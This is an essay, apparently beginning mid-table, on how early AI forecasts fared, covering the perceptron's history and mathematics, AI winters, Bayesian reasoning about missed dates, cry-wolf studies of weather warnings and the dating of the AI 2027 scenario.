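| Good, 1962 | 1978 | 16 years | 64 years | 4.0 |
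| Good, 1965 | 2000 | 35 years | 61 years | 1.7 |
| Minsky, 1967 | 1997 | 30 years | 59 years | 2.0 |
| Good, 1970 | 2004 | 34 years | 56 years | 1.6 |

All six dates were too early on any reasonable reading, but it is less clear how late some of the machines are. A reader could call the chatbots of late 2022 "really useful" artificial brains, which would end the wait for Good's 1959 machine after 63 years. The same argument applies to Minsky's "few compartments", since one program can now write essays, translate and prove theorems. It is harder to argue that Simon's "any work" or Good's ultraintelligent machine has been achieved, because each requires a machine that can do everything people can.

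Good called his 1965 forecast only more probable than not. Simon, and Minsky in 1967, did not hedge in this way, so Good's failed forecast counts less against him than theirs do against them.

### The Life quotation and McCarthy's ranges

Lists of failed predictions often include a more extreme one attributed to Minsky. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach quoted him in *Life* magazine as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied the quotation as soon as it appeared, and later called it "made up".

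Muehlhauser gives good reasons to distrust the article. Darrach called Alan Turing "Ronald" and wrote that the robot Shakey could explore the moon for months, even though it could barely manage a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, who worked on Shakey, said Darrach described seeing it hurry from office to office, although the team had never demonstrated anything for him. Minsky may still have been very optimistic in 1970, but the quotation is too doubtful to score.

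John McCarthy, who founded Stanford's AI project, is known for much wider estimates. In 1977 he said that AI needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and would take five to 500 years. Nobody can show that this estimate was too early until 2477. He may have been less cautious earlier in his career. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that McCarthy started the Stanford project in 1963 with the aim of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade, and Muehlhauser found no source for the wide ranges before 1977.

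### What other researchers expected

Most early papers on AI said nothing about dates, so the famous forecasts probably overrepresent the optimists. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, said in 1961 that a computer could in principle imitate the brain, but only if someone could describe the brain exactly, which nobody could. He suspected that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a new type of computer, whose parts worked together in groups and had no simple individual tasks. In 1963 he said that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came.

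At the same 1961 discussion, McCarthy and Minsky tried to persuade John Pierce of Bell Labs, who later chaired the ALPAC committee, to be more hopeful. Minsky offered to bet that the IBM 704, a 1950s computer, could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. Pierce asked, "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?" Muehlhauser thinks he might have believed the optimists after a few hours of reading in the 1960s, but would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce after a week.

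A survey in 1972 recorded a wider range of opinion. Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, reported the views of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. They estimated when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human:

| Expected wait | Share | Due by |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% | 1992 |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% | 2022 |
| More than 50 years | 42% | No limit |

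The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. The first group was clearly wrong, and so was the second, unless the earliest chatbots of 2022 count. The largest group has not been wrong so far, although its answer allows any later date, however distant. Nobody seems to have asked the scientists how confident they were, but only about a quarter of them shared the twenty-year view that people now associate with the whole field.

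### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

The largest early collection of forecasts appears in Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, a group concerned with advanced AI, had searched the literature back to 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave some kind of date. Stuart Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year for human-level AI:

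1. If the forecaster gave a year with a 50% chance, he used that year.
2. If the forecaster gave a range, he used its midpoint, rounded down.
3. If several experts gave dates together, he used the middle expert's.
4. If the forecast was for something slightly below or above human level, he used its date unchanged.

This made the forecasts easy to compare but discarded their uncertainty. Under the second rule, Good's "1994 ± 10" becomes 1994. McCarthy's range of five to 500 years, counted from 1977, would become 2229, a date he never suggested.

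The dates often differed by fifty years. They were most often 16 to 25 years away, in 21 of the 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of the 33 by non-experts (39%). Armstrong and Sotala took this as weak evidence that experts favour dates about twenty years away, and as a stronger hint that experts and non-experts arrive at their dates in similar ways. Nobody could yet tell whether the two groups were equally accurate, because most of the dates still lay in the future.

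They also tested the idea that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of those predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, which gives the idea little support.

Fifteen predictions had already failed by 2012, and the waits they predicted looked much like those in the whole collection. Armstrong and Sotala inferred from this that recent forecasters might be repeating the old mistakes. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* questions this inference. A forecast made in 1965 could have failed by 2012 only if it predicted a wait of less than 47 years, so the failed group leaves out longer forecasts from the same period. If the group still resembles the whole collection, early forecasters as a group probably predicted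 different waits from later ones. Fifteen cases are also too few to show that two patterns match.

Another weakness of the collection is that most of its forecasts came from a few groups. A later version contained 65 forecasts by individuals, and Muehlhauser found that about 70% of them came from three groups: five from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from futurists who knew each other in the 1990s, and 23 from people whom Alexander Kruel had interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The people who assembled the collection worked with an institute that belonged to the same circle as many of the futurists, and its website had published most of Kruel's interviews. People who knew the machine learning community better might have found quite different dates.

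## Was Rosenblatt right about machines that learn?

Simon and his colleagues tried to write down the rules of thumb that an intelligent machine would follow. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, thought a machine could learn from examples instead, by adjusting the connections in a network loosely modelled on the brain. He proposed such a network, the *perceptron*, in 1957, and by 1961 he had reported that a working one had learned to recognise letters. Descendants of his network now recognise faces, transcribe speech and write essays, but they did not clearly beat other methods at recognising pictures until 2012.

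### How a perceptron learns

Rosenblatt's basic perceptron had three kinds of unit. *Sensory units* detected light. Each *association unit* took signals from some of the sensory units and switched on if their total was high enough. The builder could choose this wiring using a table of random numbers. *Response units* gave the answer. Each connection from an association unit to a response unit had a numerical weight, and only these connections could change.

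A response unit adds up the weights of the association units that are on:

sum = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. The answer is +1 if the sum is above a threshold, here zero, and −1 if it is below. The weights change only after a wrong answer. The trainer then adds 1 to the weight of every active unit if the answer should have been +1, or subtracts 1 if it should have been −1.

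Suppose three association units have weights of 2, −1 and −3, and a picture of the letter A switches on the first and third. The sum is 2 − 3 = −1, so the machine answers −1. If the right answer for an A is +1, the weights become 3, −1 and −2. The same picture now gives 3 − 2 = 1, which is correct.

Rosenblatt (1961) proved in *Principles of Neurodynamics* that if some set of weights classifies every training picture correctly, and each picture keeps reappearing, this procedure will find such a set after a finite number of corrections. This result is called the *perceptron convergence theorem*.

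A shorter proof from 1962 shows why. Treat the weights and each picture's signals as lists of numbers, and define the length of a list as the square root of the sum of its squares. Take a perfect set of weights of length 1, which gets every picture right by a margin of at least γ, and let no picture's list be longer than R. If the weights start at zero, each correction moves them at least γ in the direction of the perfect set, so after k corrections their length is at least kγ. But a correction happens only after a mistake, when the old weights point away from the right answer, so it adds at most R² to their squared length. After k corrections their length is therefore at most R√k. Putting the two together gives kγ ≤ R√k, or

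k ≤ R² ÷ γ²

The theorem applies only if a perfect set of weights exists. It doesn't guarantee right answers for pictures the machine has never seen.

### What one layer cannot do

*Exclusive-or* is the standard example of a task with no such set of weights. The answer should be "yes" if exactly one of two inputs is on. With weights w₁ and w₂ leading straight from the inputs to a single unit with threshold θ, the four cases require:

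- neither input on: 0 ≤ θ
- only the first on: w₁ > θ
- only the second on: w₂ > θ
- both on: w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ

The second and third conditions make w₁ + w₂ greater than 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ is also greater than θ, which contradicts the fourth condition. Training therefore cannot find weights and a threshold that satisfy all four.

Two layers of units can detect when exactly one of two inputs is on. Unit A switches on if at least one input is on, and unit B only if both are. The output unit gives A a weight of 1 and B a weight of −1, and switches on if the sum is above 0.5.

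| Inputs | A | B | A − B | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | no |

Rosenblatt's perceptrons could compute exclusive-or because they had association units between the inputs and the response unit. The common claim that they could not is true of inputs wired directly to a response unit. Rosenblatt noted that a system without association units could not learn every classification. He also proved that a perceptron with one association unit for every possible picture could represent any classification. But a grid of 400 points that are either light or dark has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible pictures, or about 10¹²⁰, so the proof did not show what anyone could build. Rosenblatt himself called the design uneconomical.

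### Rosenblatt's claims and the newspapers' claims

In the summer of 1958, Rosenblatt wrote in his laboratory's magazine that people were "about to witness the birth" of a machine that could identify its surroundings "without any human training or control" (Rosenblatt, 1958). He expected a working model within a year. In principle, he wrote, a perceptron could read print and handwriting and respond to spoken commands. A machine that could translate speech was, in his view, one stage further on. He also thought perceptrons might find references and write abstracts for scientists and, in the more distant future, fly and land aircraft or travel into space as robot passengers and describe new environments.

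He gave no dates for these uses. He warned that "we cannot expect practical applications in the immediate future", and that the next stage might take two years or ten. His evidence was mostly mathematical. He calculated that after seeing 100 squares and 100 circles, a perceptron with 100 association units for each answer would be right 92% of the time on shapes it had seen and 85% on new ones. Simulations on an IBM 704 computer agreed with the theory, but he was still testing the version that was supposed to learn without a teacher.

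The Navy, which was funding the work, was less careful. The Office of Naval Research's *Digital Computer Newsletter* (1958) stated that Rosenblatt had "successfully demonstrated and proven" the concept of a machine that needed no training, and that the pilot model was about a year away. The *New York Times* reported on 8 July 1958 that the Navy expected the machine to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. It also reported that the first one would be ready in about a year and cost about $100,000. The newsletter did not mention walking or consciousness.

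Rosenblatt may have supplied some of this himself. Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond* quotes him as saying at the time that "it would be possible to build brains" that reproduced themselves on an assembly line and were conscious of their existence. He was describing what was possible, but the newspaper presented it in its first sentence as something the Navy expected.

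Rosenblatt later compared the press to "a pack of happy bloodhounds" and complained of a Tulsa headline about a Frankenstein monster. He insisted that a perceptron was "first and foremost a brain model", and *The Perceptron* (Rosenblatt, 1958), his main scientific paper of that year, does begin with questions about how living things store information. But reporters did not invent the excitement, since his own magazine article introduced a machine that "responds like the human mind".

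### What the Mark I did

Rosenblatt's team built the Mark I Perceptron, which had 400 light sensors, 512 association units and eight response units. Electric motors turned dials to change the weights, and a panel of plug-in wires set the connections. *Mark I Perceptron Operators' Manual* (Hay, Lynch and Smith, 1960) is dated 15 February 1960.

In the letter experiments, a trainer supplied the right answers. The Mark I learned to identify eight block letters shown in different places. It also learned the whole alphabet after about 15 showings of each letter, but only when every letter stayed in a fixed position. That was about the limit of its capacity. When the team tried to teach it the alphabet in two typefaces at once, its accuracy never rose above about 85%. At that level of difficulty, moving a letter was likely to make it fail.

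Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* describes film from the mid-1960s in which a researcher teaches the machine to tell men's faces from women's. The machine classifies George Harrison of the Beatles as a woman, apparently because of his hair, and the researcher flips a switch marked "wrong".

Rosenblatt had narrowed his expectations by 1961. He thought the most likely uses were reading characters, recognising clearly separated spoken words, and picking out objects against plain backgrounds. He admitted that simple perceptrons generalised poorly and could not pick out one object in a cluttered scene.

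### Minsky and Papert's proofs and their guess

In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and the mathematician Seymour Papert examined networks with fixed association units and one layer of adjustable weights, as in the Mark I. They asked how much of the picture each association unit needed as input.

Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron can determine whether the number of lit points is odd or even only if at least one association unit is connected to every point. Exclusive-or is the smallest case, with two points. They also proved that to determine whether a figure is all in one piece, a perceptron needs at least one unit connected to a number of points that grows without limit as the picture gets larger. A perceptron whose units are each connected to only a small patch therefore can't do either task on a large picture, however long it is trained.

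These theorems are still true, but they don't cover networks that can adjust several layers. For those, Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile", which turned out to be wrong. They had called confirming or rejecting that judgment an important research problem, and allowed that somebody might find a powerful learning theorem for such networks.

### How to train the earlier layers

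Training a network with several adjustable layers requires working out how much each unit in the middle layers contributed to a mistake. The trainer knows what the output should have been, but not what any of those units should have done.

Rosenblatt had worked on this in 1961 and used the phrase "back-propagating error correction". He found that if two middle units start with identical connections, any fixed rule that uses only local information changes them identically, so they can never take on the different jobs that A and B have in the exclusive-or network. He therefore assigned blame for errors partly at random. In simulations, small perceptrons trained this way learned to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones better than those with a fixed first layer, but only if the early connections changed slowly, because fast changes made the network unstable. He listed an efficient way of training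 these connections among the unsolved problems.

Part of the difficulty was that his units were either on or off. A small change to an early weight usually changed nothing at the output, and so gave no clue about which way to adjust it. The modern method, *backpropagation*, uses units whose output rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as their input grows. Calculus then gives the effect of every weight on the error:

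1. Run the network forward and compare its output with the target.
2. Calculate the output unit's error signal, (output − target) × output × (1 − output).
3. For each middle unit, multiply this signal by the weight connecting the two, then by the middle unit's own output × (1 − output).
4. Change each weight by a small amount in the direction that reduces the error.

Suppose the output is 0.7 and the target is 1. The output unit's signal is −0.3 × 0.7 × 0.3 = −0.063. A middle unit with an output of 0.5 and a connecting weight of 2 gets a signal of −0.063 × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.0315. The negative sign means that more activity in the middle unit would reduce the error, so the weights from its active inputs increase. One backward pass computes these signals for the whole network and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Random starting weights keep the middle units from staying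 identical.

Several people found the method independently. Henry Kelley and Arthur Bryson used similar calculations around 1960 to plan the best flight paths for aircraft and rockets. Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish student, published the general procedure for computer programs in 1970 without mentioning neural networks. Paul Werbos described it in his 1974 Harvard thesis and later applied it to neural networks. David Parker and Yann LeCun found versions of it in the mid-1980s. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams persuaded many more researchers with a paper in *Nature* and a longer book chapter, which showed that middle units could learn useful features by themselves. Their examples included exclusive-or.

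### From ZIP codes to ImageNet

LeCun's team at Bell Labs soon used backpropagation to read handwritten ZIP codes for the US Postal Service. In 1989 their network misread 5% of the digits in a test. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a much larger network in a contest based on ImageNet, a collection of photographs that people had labelled over the internet. Each program could make five guesses from a thousand categories for each photograph. Their network's guesses left out the right category 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the next best team, and researchers in the field quickly switched to neural networks.

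| | Mark I, about 1960 | ZIP-code network, 1989 | ImageNet network, 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 26 letters, shown repeatedly | 7,291 digits | 1.2 million photographs |
| Adjustable weights | 512 | 9,760 | 60 million |
| Hardware | Motors and dials | One workstation | Two graphics processors |
| Training time | About 15 showings per letter | 3 days | 5 to 6 days |

The graphics processors came from the computer games industry, and nobody working on perceptrons in 1958 could have known that it would exist.

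### Why did it take so long?

Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, disputes the usual story that Minsky and Papert showed neural networks to be a dead end. He argues that this reading of their proofs became official because *symbolic AI*, the approach based on written rules, was becoming established and had gained control over money and authority. Researchers closer to the work had read the proofs in different ways. Papert (1988) also mocked the usual story as a fairy tale about two sister sciences in which he had a leading role.

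Olazaran is right that the theorems could not have settled the matter alone, since they did not cover the networks that later succeeded. But some researchers gave up before the book appeared. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had tried and failed to train several layers, then turned to filters for communications, while a group at the Stanford Research Institute moved on to Shakey the robot. In *A Sociological History of the Neural Network Controversy*, Olazaran (1993) calls the training of multilayer networks a "reverse salient", meaning a lagging part that holds back a whole system. His own history is therefore compatible with a technical explanation. The approach also lost its best-known advocate when Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

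Others blame the hardware. A commenter on *The Perceptron Controversy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that special circuits for neural networks would have been unaffordable 20 years earlier because they needed so much silicon. Rosenblatt complained in 1961 that computers were too slow and had too little memory to simulate the larger networks he wanted.

A rough calculation helps to separate these explanations. The ZIP-code network had 64,660 connections, many of which shared a weight, and it went through its training digits 23 times. Counting the backward pass as twice the work of the forward pass, it needed about

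23 × 7,291 × 64,660 × 3 ≈ 33 billion multiplications

with an addition for each. An IBM 704 took about a third of a millisecond to do one of each, so the training would have taken about four months. That would have been very expensive, and somebody would first have had to collect and digitise the handwriting, but it was not out of the question. The ImageNet network would have taken the same machine more than two million years.

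The lack of a training method probably explains most of the delay in building small, useful networks, while the lack of data and computing power explains the wait from 1986 to 2012. Olazaran's explanation is most convincing for the 1970s and early 1980s, when the method existed but few people were working on networks that could use it. With more support, researchers might have had a ZIP-code reader ten years sooner, but it is hard to see how any amount of support could have produced the 2012 result in 1980.

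### The 1958 claims today

| Claim | Made by | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Identify surroundings without human training | Rosenblatt | Partly met. Meta's DINO networks learn to group pictures without labels, but people choose the pictures and the training goal |
| Read print and handwriting, respond to speech | Rosenblatt | Met by ChatGPT and many phones |
| Translate speech | Rosenblatt | Met by Google Translate for common languages, with mistakes |
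| Find references and write abstracts | Rosenblatt | Met by chatbots with web search, with mistakes |
| Fly and land aircraft | Rosenblatt | Met, but mostly without neural networks. Airliners were landing automatically in the 1960s |
| Describe new environments in space | Rosenblatt | Partly met. NASA's Perseverance rover steers itself and can select rocks to study, but scientists on Earth do most of the interpreting |
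| See, talk and write | *New York Times* | Met by ChatGPT |
| Walk | *New York Times* | Met by robots such as Boston Dynamics' Atlas |
| Reproduce itself | *New York Times* | Not met. Programs can copy themselves, but no machine builds another from raw materials without people |
| Be conscious | *New York Times* | Open. Researchers have no agreed test |

The newspaper described one machine with all these abilities. A walking robot connected to a language model comes closest, but it can't reproduce, and nobody knows how to tell whether it is conscious.

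Only the prediction of a pilot model included a date. The model, the Mark I, existed by February 1960 at the latest, 19 months after the announcement, so the wait was at most about 1.6 times as long as predicted. The match was only partial, because the Mark I needed a trainer to learn its letters and Rosenblatt had promised a machine that would form its own categories. His other claims get no timing score, even though more than fifty years passed before the breakthrough with ImageNet, because he never said how long they would take.

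Rosenblatt was less accurate about the order in which abilities would come. In 1961 he wrote that translation and problem-solving programs were struggling because words were only code numbers to a computer. He thought a machine would probably have to share people's experience of seeing and hearing before it could be truly useful at solving problems. Language models learned to translate, answer questions and write programs from text alone, before developers added pictures and sound.

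## Did missed dates discredit sound claims about AI?

Support for AI as a whole, not just neural networks, fell in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, periods known as *AI winters*. Evidence from the time supports only part of the common explanation, which is that researchers kept promising machines by dates they then missed, until funders stopped believing them. If that explanation is right, the missed dates did lasting harm by making people doubt sound claims about what machines could eventually do.

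### Lighthill's report

In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications to fund AI research. It asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician who had never worked in the field, for an independent opinion. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers. In the *Lighthill Report* (1973), he approved of automating particular tasks and of using computers to study the brain, but saw little value in the general research between the two, which he called "building robots". This research included programs that solved puzzles or discussed toy blocks on an imaginary table.

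Missed predictions did count against the field. Lighthill wrote of the "lamentable failure" of inflated claims. Respected scientists were still making such claims in letters to him, saying that an all-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He thought it wise to check such letters against the record of earlier predictions.

Most of Lighthill's case, however, rested on what the programs could do and didn't depend on anyone having predicted a date. The best chess programs played like experienced amateurs at English county clubs. Machine translation had used up enormous sums and produced little. Programs succeeded only when their programmers supplied detailed knowledge of one narrow subject. Lighthill blamed the *combinatorial explosion*, the rapid growth in possibilities that also makes it hard for a chess program to look many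 moves ahead.

His own predictions were mostly about timing, and he refused to speculate beyond 2000. He reported that people who had studied the work generally believed no program would learn and organise a large body of knowledge for itself in the twentieth century, and they were about right. He was too pessimistic about machines reading handwriting, which he said appeared "completely out of reach", since LeCun's network was reading handwritten ZIP codes 17 years later.

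The report caused a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics and funders that lasted almost a decade, according to an overview published with it. One history that Muehlhauser quotes says the government ended its support for AI research at all but two universities.

### McCarthy's reply

McCarthy (1974) answered Lighthill in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* with *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"*. He objected that Lighthill's categories left out the field's main purpose, the study of how to represent information and solve problems, whether the solver was a person or a machine. The psychologist Stuart Sutherland made a similar objection in comments printed with the report. McCarthy added that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that much of their work was finding ways to reduce it.

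McCarthy conceded more about dates. He wrote that every so often somebody invented a general scheme that was supposed to solve any problem once it had the right knowledge. Belief in two of these schemes had led to published predictions that computers would reach certain levels by certain times, and the predictions might have come true if the schemes had worked. He said it would be "a great relief" to everyone else in AI if the inventors were more guarded.

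He had himself bet £250 that chess programs would play much better by 1978, and he lost. But he didn't see how anyone could say by what date programs had to master chess for the field not to be a disappointment. He thought AI had been "only moderately successful", as one might expect with a difficult problem.

### Was there a winter in the 1970s?

In the United States, the Mansfield Amendment pushed the Defense Department's research agency to fund work with a military purpose instead of basic research. The amendment applied to defence research generally, so it would have hurt AI laboratories even if they had met every date they had predicted.

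Muehlhauser compares two accounts that disagree about how bad the decade was. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote a standard AI textbook, call 1966 to 1973 "a dose of reality", citing the ALPAC report on machine translation, Minsky and Papert's book and the Lighthill report. Nils Nilsson, who worked in the field at the time, calls roughly 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes". He accepts that the Lighthill report and the Mansfield Amendment caused difficulties for basic research, but says the promise of useful applications kept total funding up.

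The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Russell and Norvig describe the loss of support for machine translation, neural networks and British research, while Nilsson describes total funding from government and industry. One laboratory could lose its grant for general research while another got money for a program that analysed chemicals. The inventor Danny Hillis remembered MIT's AI laboratory in 1974 as being in "explosive growth". When he returned as a graduate student a few years later, the problems looked harder because methods that worked in simple demonstrations failed on larger problems. He describes technical disappointment in a laboratory that was still growing, which doesn't fit a general winter caused by broken promises.

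### Expert systems and the Fifth Generation

AI funding in the early 1980s went largely to *expert systems*, programs that applied the rules a specialist would use in one narrow field. One of them, R1, worked out the parts needed for orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. DuPont had 100 expert systems in use by 1988. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

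In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. American companies formed a research consortium in response, and Britain's Alvey programme restored the funding that AI research had lost after the Lighthill report.

Researchers introduced the term "AI winter" during this boom, as a warning in a 1984 panel discussion. The moderator, Drew McDermott, feared that expectations were too high and would "eventually result in disaster". Two years earlier Patrick Winston of MIT had complained to *Fortune* that when money was scarce, researchers had found themselves "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration".

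The AI boom collapsed in the late 1980s, as some had feared, and the Fifth Generation project finished its ten years without producing the intelligent computers it had promised. This is the best evidence for the common story that missed dates discredited AI, because a government had set a deadline and missed it. But expert systems also had limits that critics had described in advance. In 1984 Minsky and Roger Schank argued that these systems mostly used twenty-year-old techniques that cheaper computers had made practical. *Fortune* expected them to improve on human experts in only a few very specialised uses. Companies that had bought disappointing programs had reason to stop buying, regardless of when anyone had predicted human-level AI would arrive.

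Few people gave such dates anyway. Muehlhauser concludes that the excitement of the 1980s was mainly about narrow commercial programs. The large collection of AI forecasts described earlier includes only three published between 1971 and 1992, two by Hans Moravec and one by David Waltz. All three extrapolated from trends in computing power and had little to do with expert systems.

### Why experts went quiet

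After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as something that might come within a few decades, and Muehlhauser knows of no survey that asked them about it between 1972 and 2005. He thinks this was partly because they had learned from the failure of the early forecasts. This gap in discussion is some of the most direct evidence of lost credibility. In 1976 McDermott wrote that AI had "always been on the border of respectability", which suggests that even people in the field worried about its reputation.

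Some researchers may have stopped naming dates because they feared ridicule, as people feared admitting an interest in machine translation after ALPAC. Others may have had no early date to publish because they had found the problem harder than they expected. Only the first group would show that missed dates discredited a sound claim, and the collection of forecasts doesn't show which researchers belonged to it.

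### How much should a missed date count?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives an answer. Suppose a reader is 90% sure that a machine is possible. Let *a* be the chance, if it is possible, that someone builds it by the forecast date. An impossible machine is certain to miss the date, so after a miss

P(possible) = 0.9 × (1 − a) ÷ [0.9 × (1 − a) + 0.1]

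If *a* is 20%, this gives 0.72 ÷ 0.82, or about 0.88, so the miss should hardly change the reader's mind. If *a* is 95%, it gives 0.045 ÷ 0.145, or about 0.31, and the reader should now think the machine is probably impossible.

The value of *a* has to be the reader's own estimate. If a forecaster is 95% sure of a date and the reader gives it a 20% chance, the reader should still end up at 0.88. In the 1972 survey of computer scientists, 27% expected human-level AI within twenty years. Someone who began 90% sure that human-level AI was possible, and treated that 27% as the chance of arrival by 1992, should still have been 87% sure it was possible after the date passed.

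A miss ought to do far more damage to the forecaster. Suppose everyone agrees that the machine is possible, and the reader gives even odds that the forecaster knows how long it will take. A forecaster who knows will be right about 95% of such confident dates, and one who doesn't will be right about 20%. After a miss, the chance that this forecaster knows falls from 50% to

0.5 × 0.05 ÷ (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 6%

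Repeated misses eventually weaken the claim that a technology can be built. If a reader starts out 90% confident in that claim, and each predicted date would have a 20% chance of being met if the claim were true, the reader's confidence should fall to about 75% after five misses and 9% after twenty.

A government that wants results within ten years can reasonably stop paying for a machine it expects to take fifty, without doubting that the machine is possible. Cuts to research funding are therefore weak evidence that funders thought the machine was impossible.

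### An experiment with icy roads

People may not follow Bayes' rule when they reason. After enough false alarms they may ignore a true one, as in the fable of the boy who cried wolf. Psychologists have tested this with weather forecasts, where false alarms are common enough to study.

LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, asked students at the University of Washington to play the manager of a road maintenance company and decide on each of 60 nights whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000, and failing to salt before a freeze cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of a freeze was above 20% (1,000 ÷ 5,000). Most participants got advice from a computer aid, which LeClerc set to recommend salt at different levels of risk. It froze on 18 of the nights. The missed freezes in the table were calculated from his other figures.

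| Aid recommends salt at a risk of | Warnings | False alarms | Missed freezes | Average trust (1 to 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | 2.33 |
| 20% or more | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | 2.63 |
| 30% or more | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | 2.74 |
| 40% or more | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | 2.76 |

Trust rose as false alarms fell, with a difference of 0.43 points between the top and bottom rows, or a little under half a standard deviation. But people were most willing to follow the aid in the two middle rows. They trusted the quietest aid most but took little notice of it, presumably because it missed so many freezes.

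*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports an experiment whose analysis covered 354 people. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, LeClerc and Joslyn called it the first controlled evidence they knew of for a significant cry-wolf effect in weather decisions. Other researchers have cited it as showing no effect. Both descriptions have some basis. Across all four settings the effect was statistically significant, but cutting false alarms from 64% to 60%, a change a forecaster might realistically make, had no significant effect on trust, compliance or the quality of decisions.

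Telling people the probability of a freeze worked better. When the aid that advised salting at a 20% chance also gave the probability, participants followed its advice more often and their expected cost fell from about $1,050 to $991 a night. Their trust also rose, though that could have been chance. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, a study of a similar game, likewise found recommendations alone less effective than probabilities, because their false certainty made them more prone to the cry-wolf effect. Giving both a recommendation and a probability kept most of the benefit of each.

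### Tornado warnings

About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms, and field studies disagree about their effects. The economists Simmons and Sutter found that tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 killed and injured more people where false alarms were more common. A rise of one standard deviation in the local false-alarm ratio raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%. But casualty figures don't show whether anyone ignored a warning.

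In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) surveyed people within a month of a real tornado warning about what they had done in response. A county's actual false-alarm ratio predicted whether residents took protective action, but not how common they thought false alarms were. This does not fit the fable of the boy who cried wolf well, because the villagers there stop coming when they remember his earlier lies. Other differences between the counties may explain part of the result.

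Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found that a county's false alarm ratio did not predict whether people took protective action. People who thought false alarms were frequent were more likely to take shelter. But the counties had fairly similar ratios, averaging about 88%, and around 30% of participants lived where every recorded warning had been false, so a real effect would have been hard to detect.

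Together, the studies make a moderate cry-wolf effect plausible, at least for some people. They apply only loosely to AI, because a tornado warning expires within the hour and another soon follows, while a forecast of human-level AI may take decades to be proved wrong. Funders and scientists also judge AI forecasts, and they can examine the reasons behind a date.

### The year in the title of AI 2027

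In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and several co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed story of how AI might overtake people within a few years. When they began writing, 2027 was the middle of Kokotajlo's range. By publication his estimate had moved to 2028, and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031. The group kept 2027 because changing a nearly finished draft would have taken a lot of work and the others still found that year plausible. They have since revised their dates again.

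Some readers who shared their concern thought the title was a mistake. One argued that if 2027 passes quietly, many people will decide that the authors are always wrong and miss the point of the warning, and that a year nearer 2030 would have stayed relevant for longer. 2027 hasn't begun, so nobody knows how the public will react. By the arithmetic above, a reader who gave 2027 a modest chance should change their mind very little if the year passes quietly, but someone who remembers only the title may treat it as a promise.

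The philosopher Toby Ord, who argues for planning over a wide range of dates, suggests telling people that leading forecasters can't rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. This is close to what worked in the weather experiments, but it is harder to remember than a single year, and some people find even two dates confusing.

### The case for naming an early date

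A warning can be justified even if the event probably won't happen. A road manager should salt the roads when the risk of ice is 20%, even though the salt will be unnecessary on four out of five such nights. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance of a disaster by 2027 has the same reason to speak up, even though the warning will usually turn out to be early.

Warning less often has its own drawbacks, as the missed freezes in the table show. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that American forecasters reduced false alarms by waiting for stronger evidence, without becoming more skilful. They therefore missed more tornadoes and gave people less time to take cover. In science, the custom is to stay silent until the evidence is strong. Ord thinks that custom is wrong here, because governments need whatever partial evidence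 exists.

Defenders of *AI 2027* also value its detail. A story with dated steps gives critics something definite to check, and a plan is easier to follow without allowances for delay. These are good reasons to publish an early scenario, but its title or first paragraph could still state its probability.

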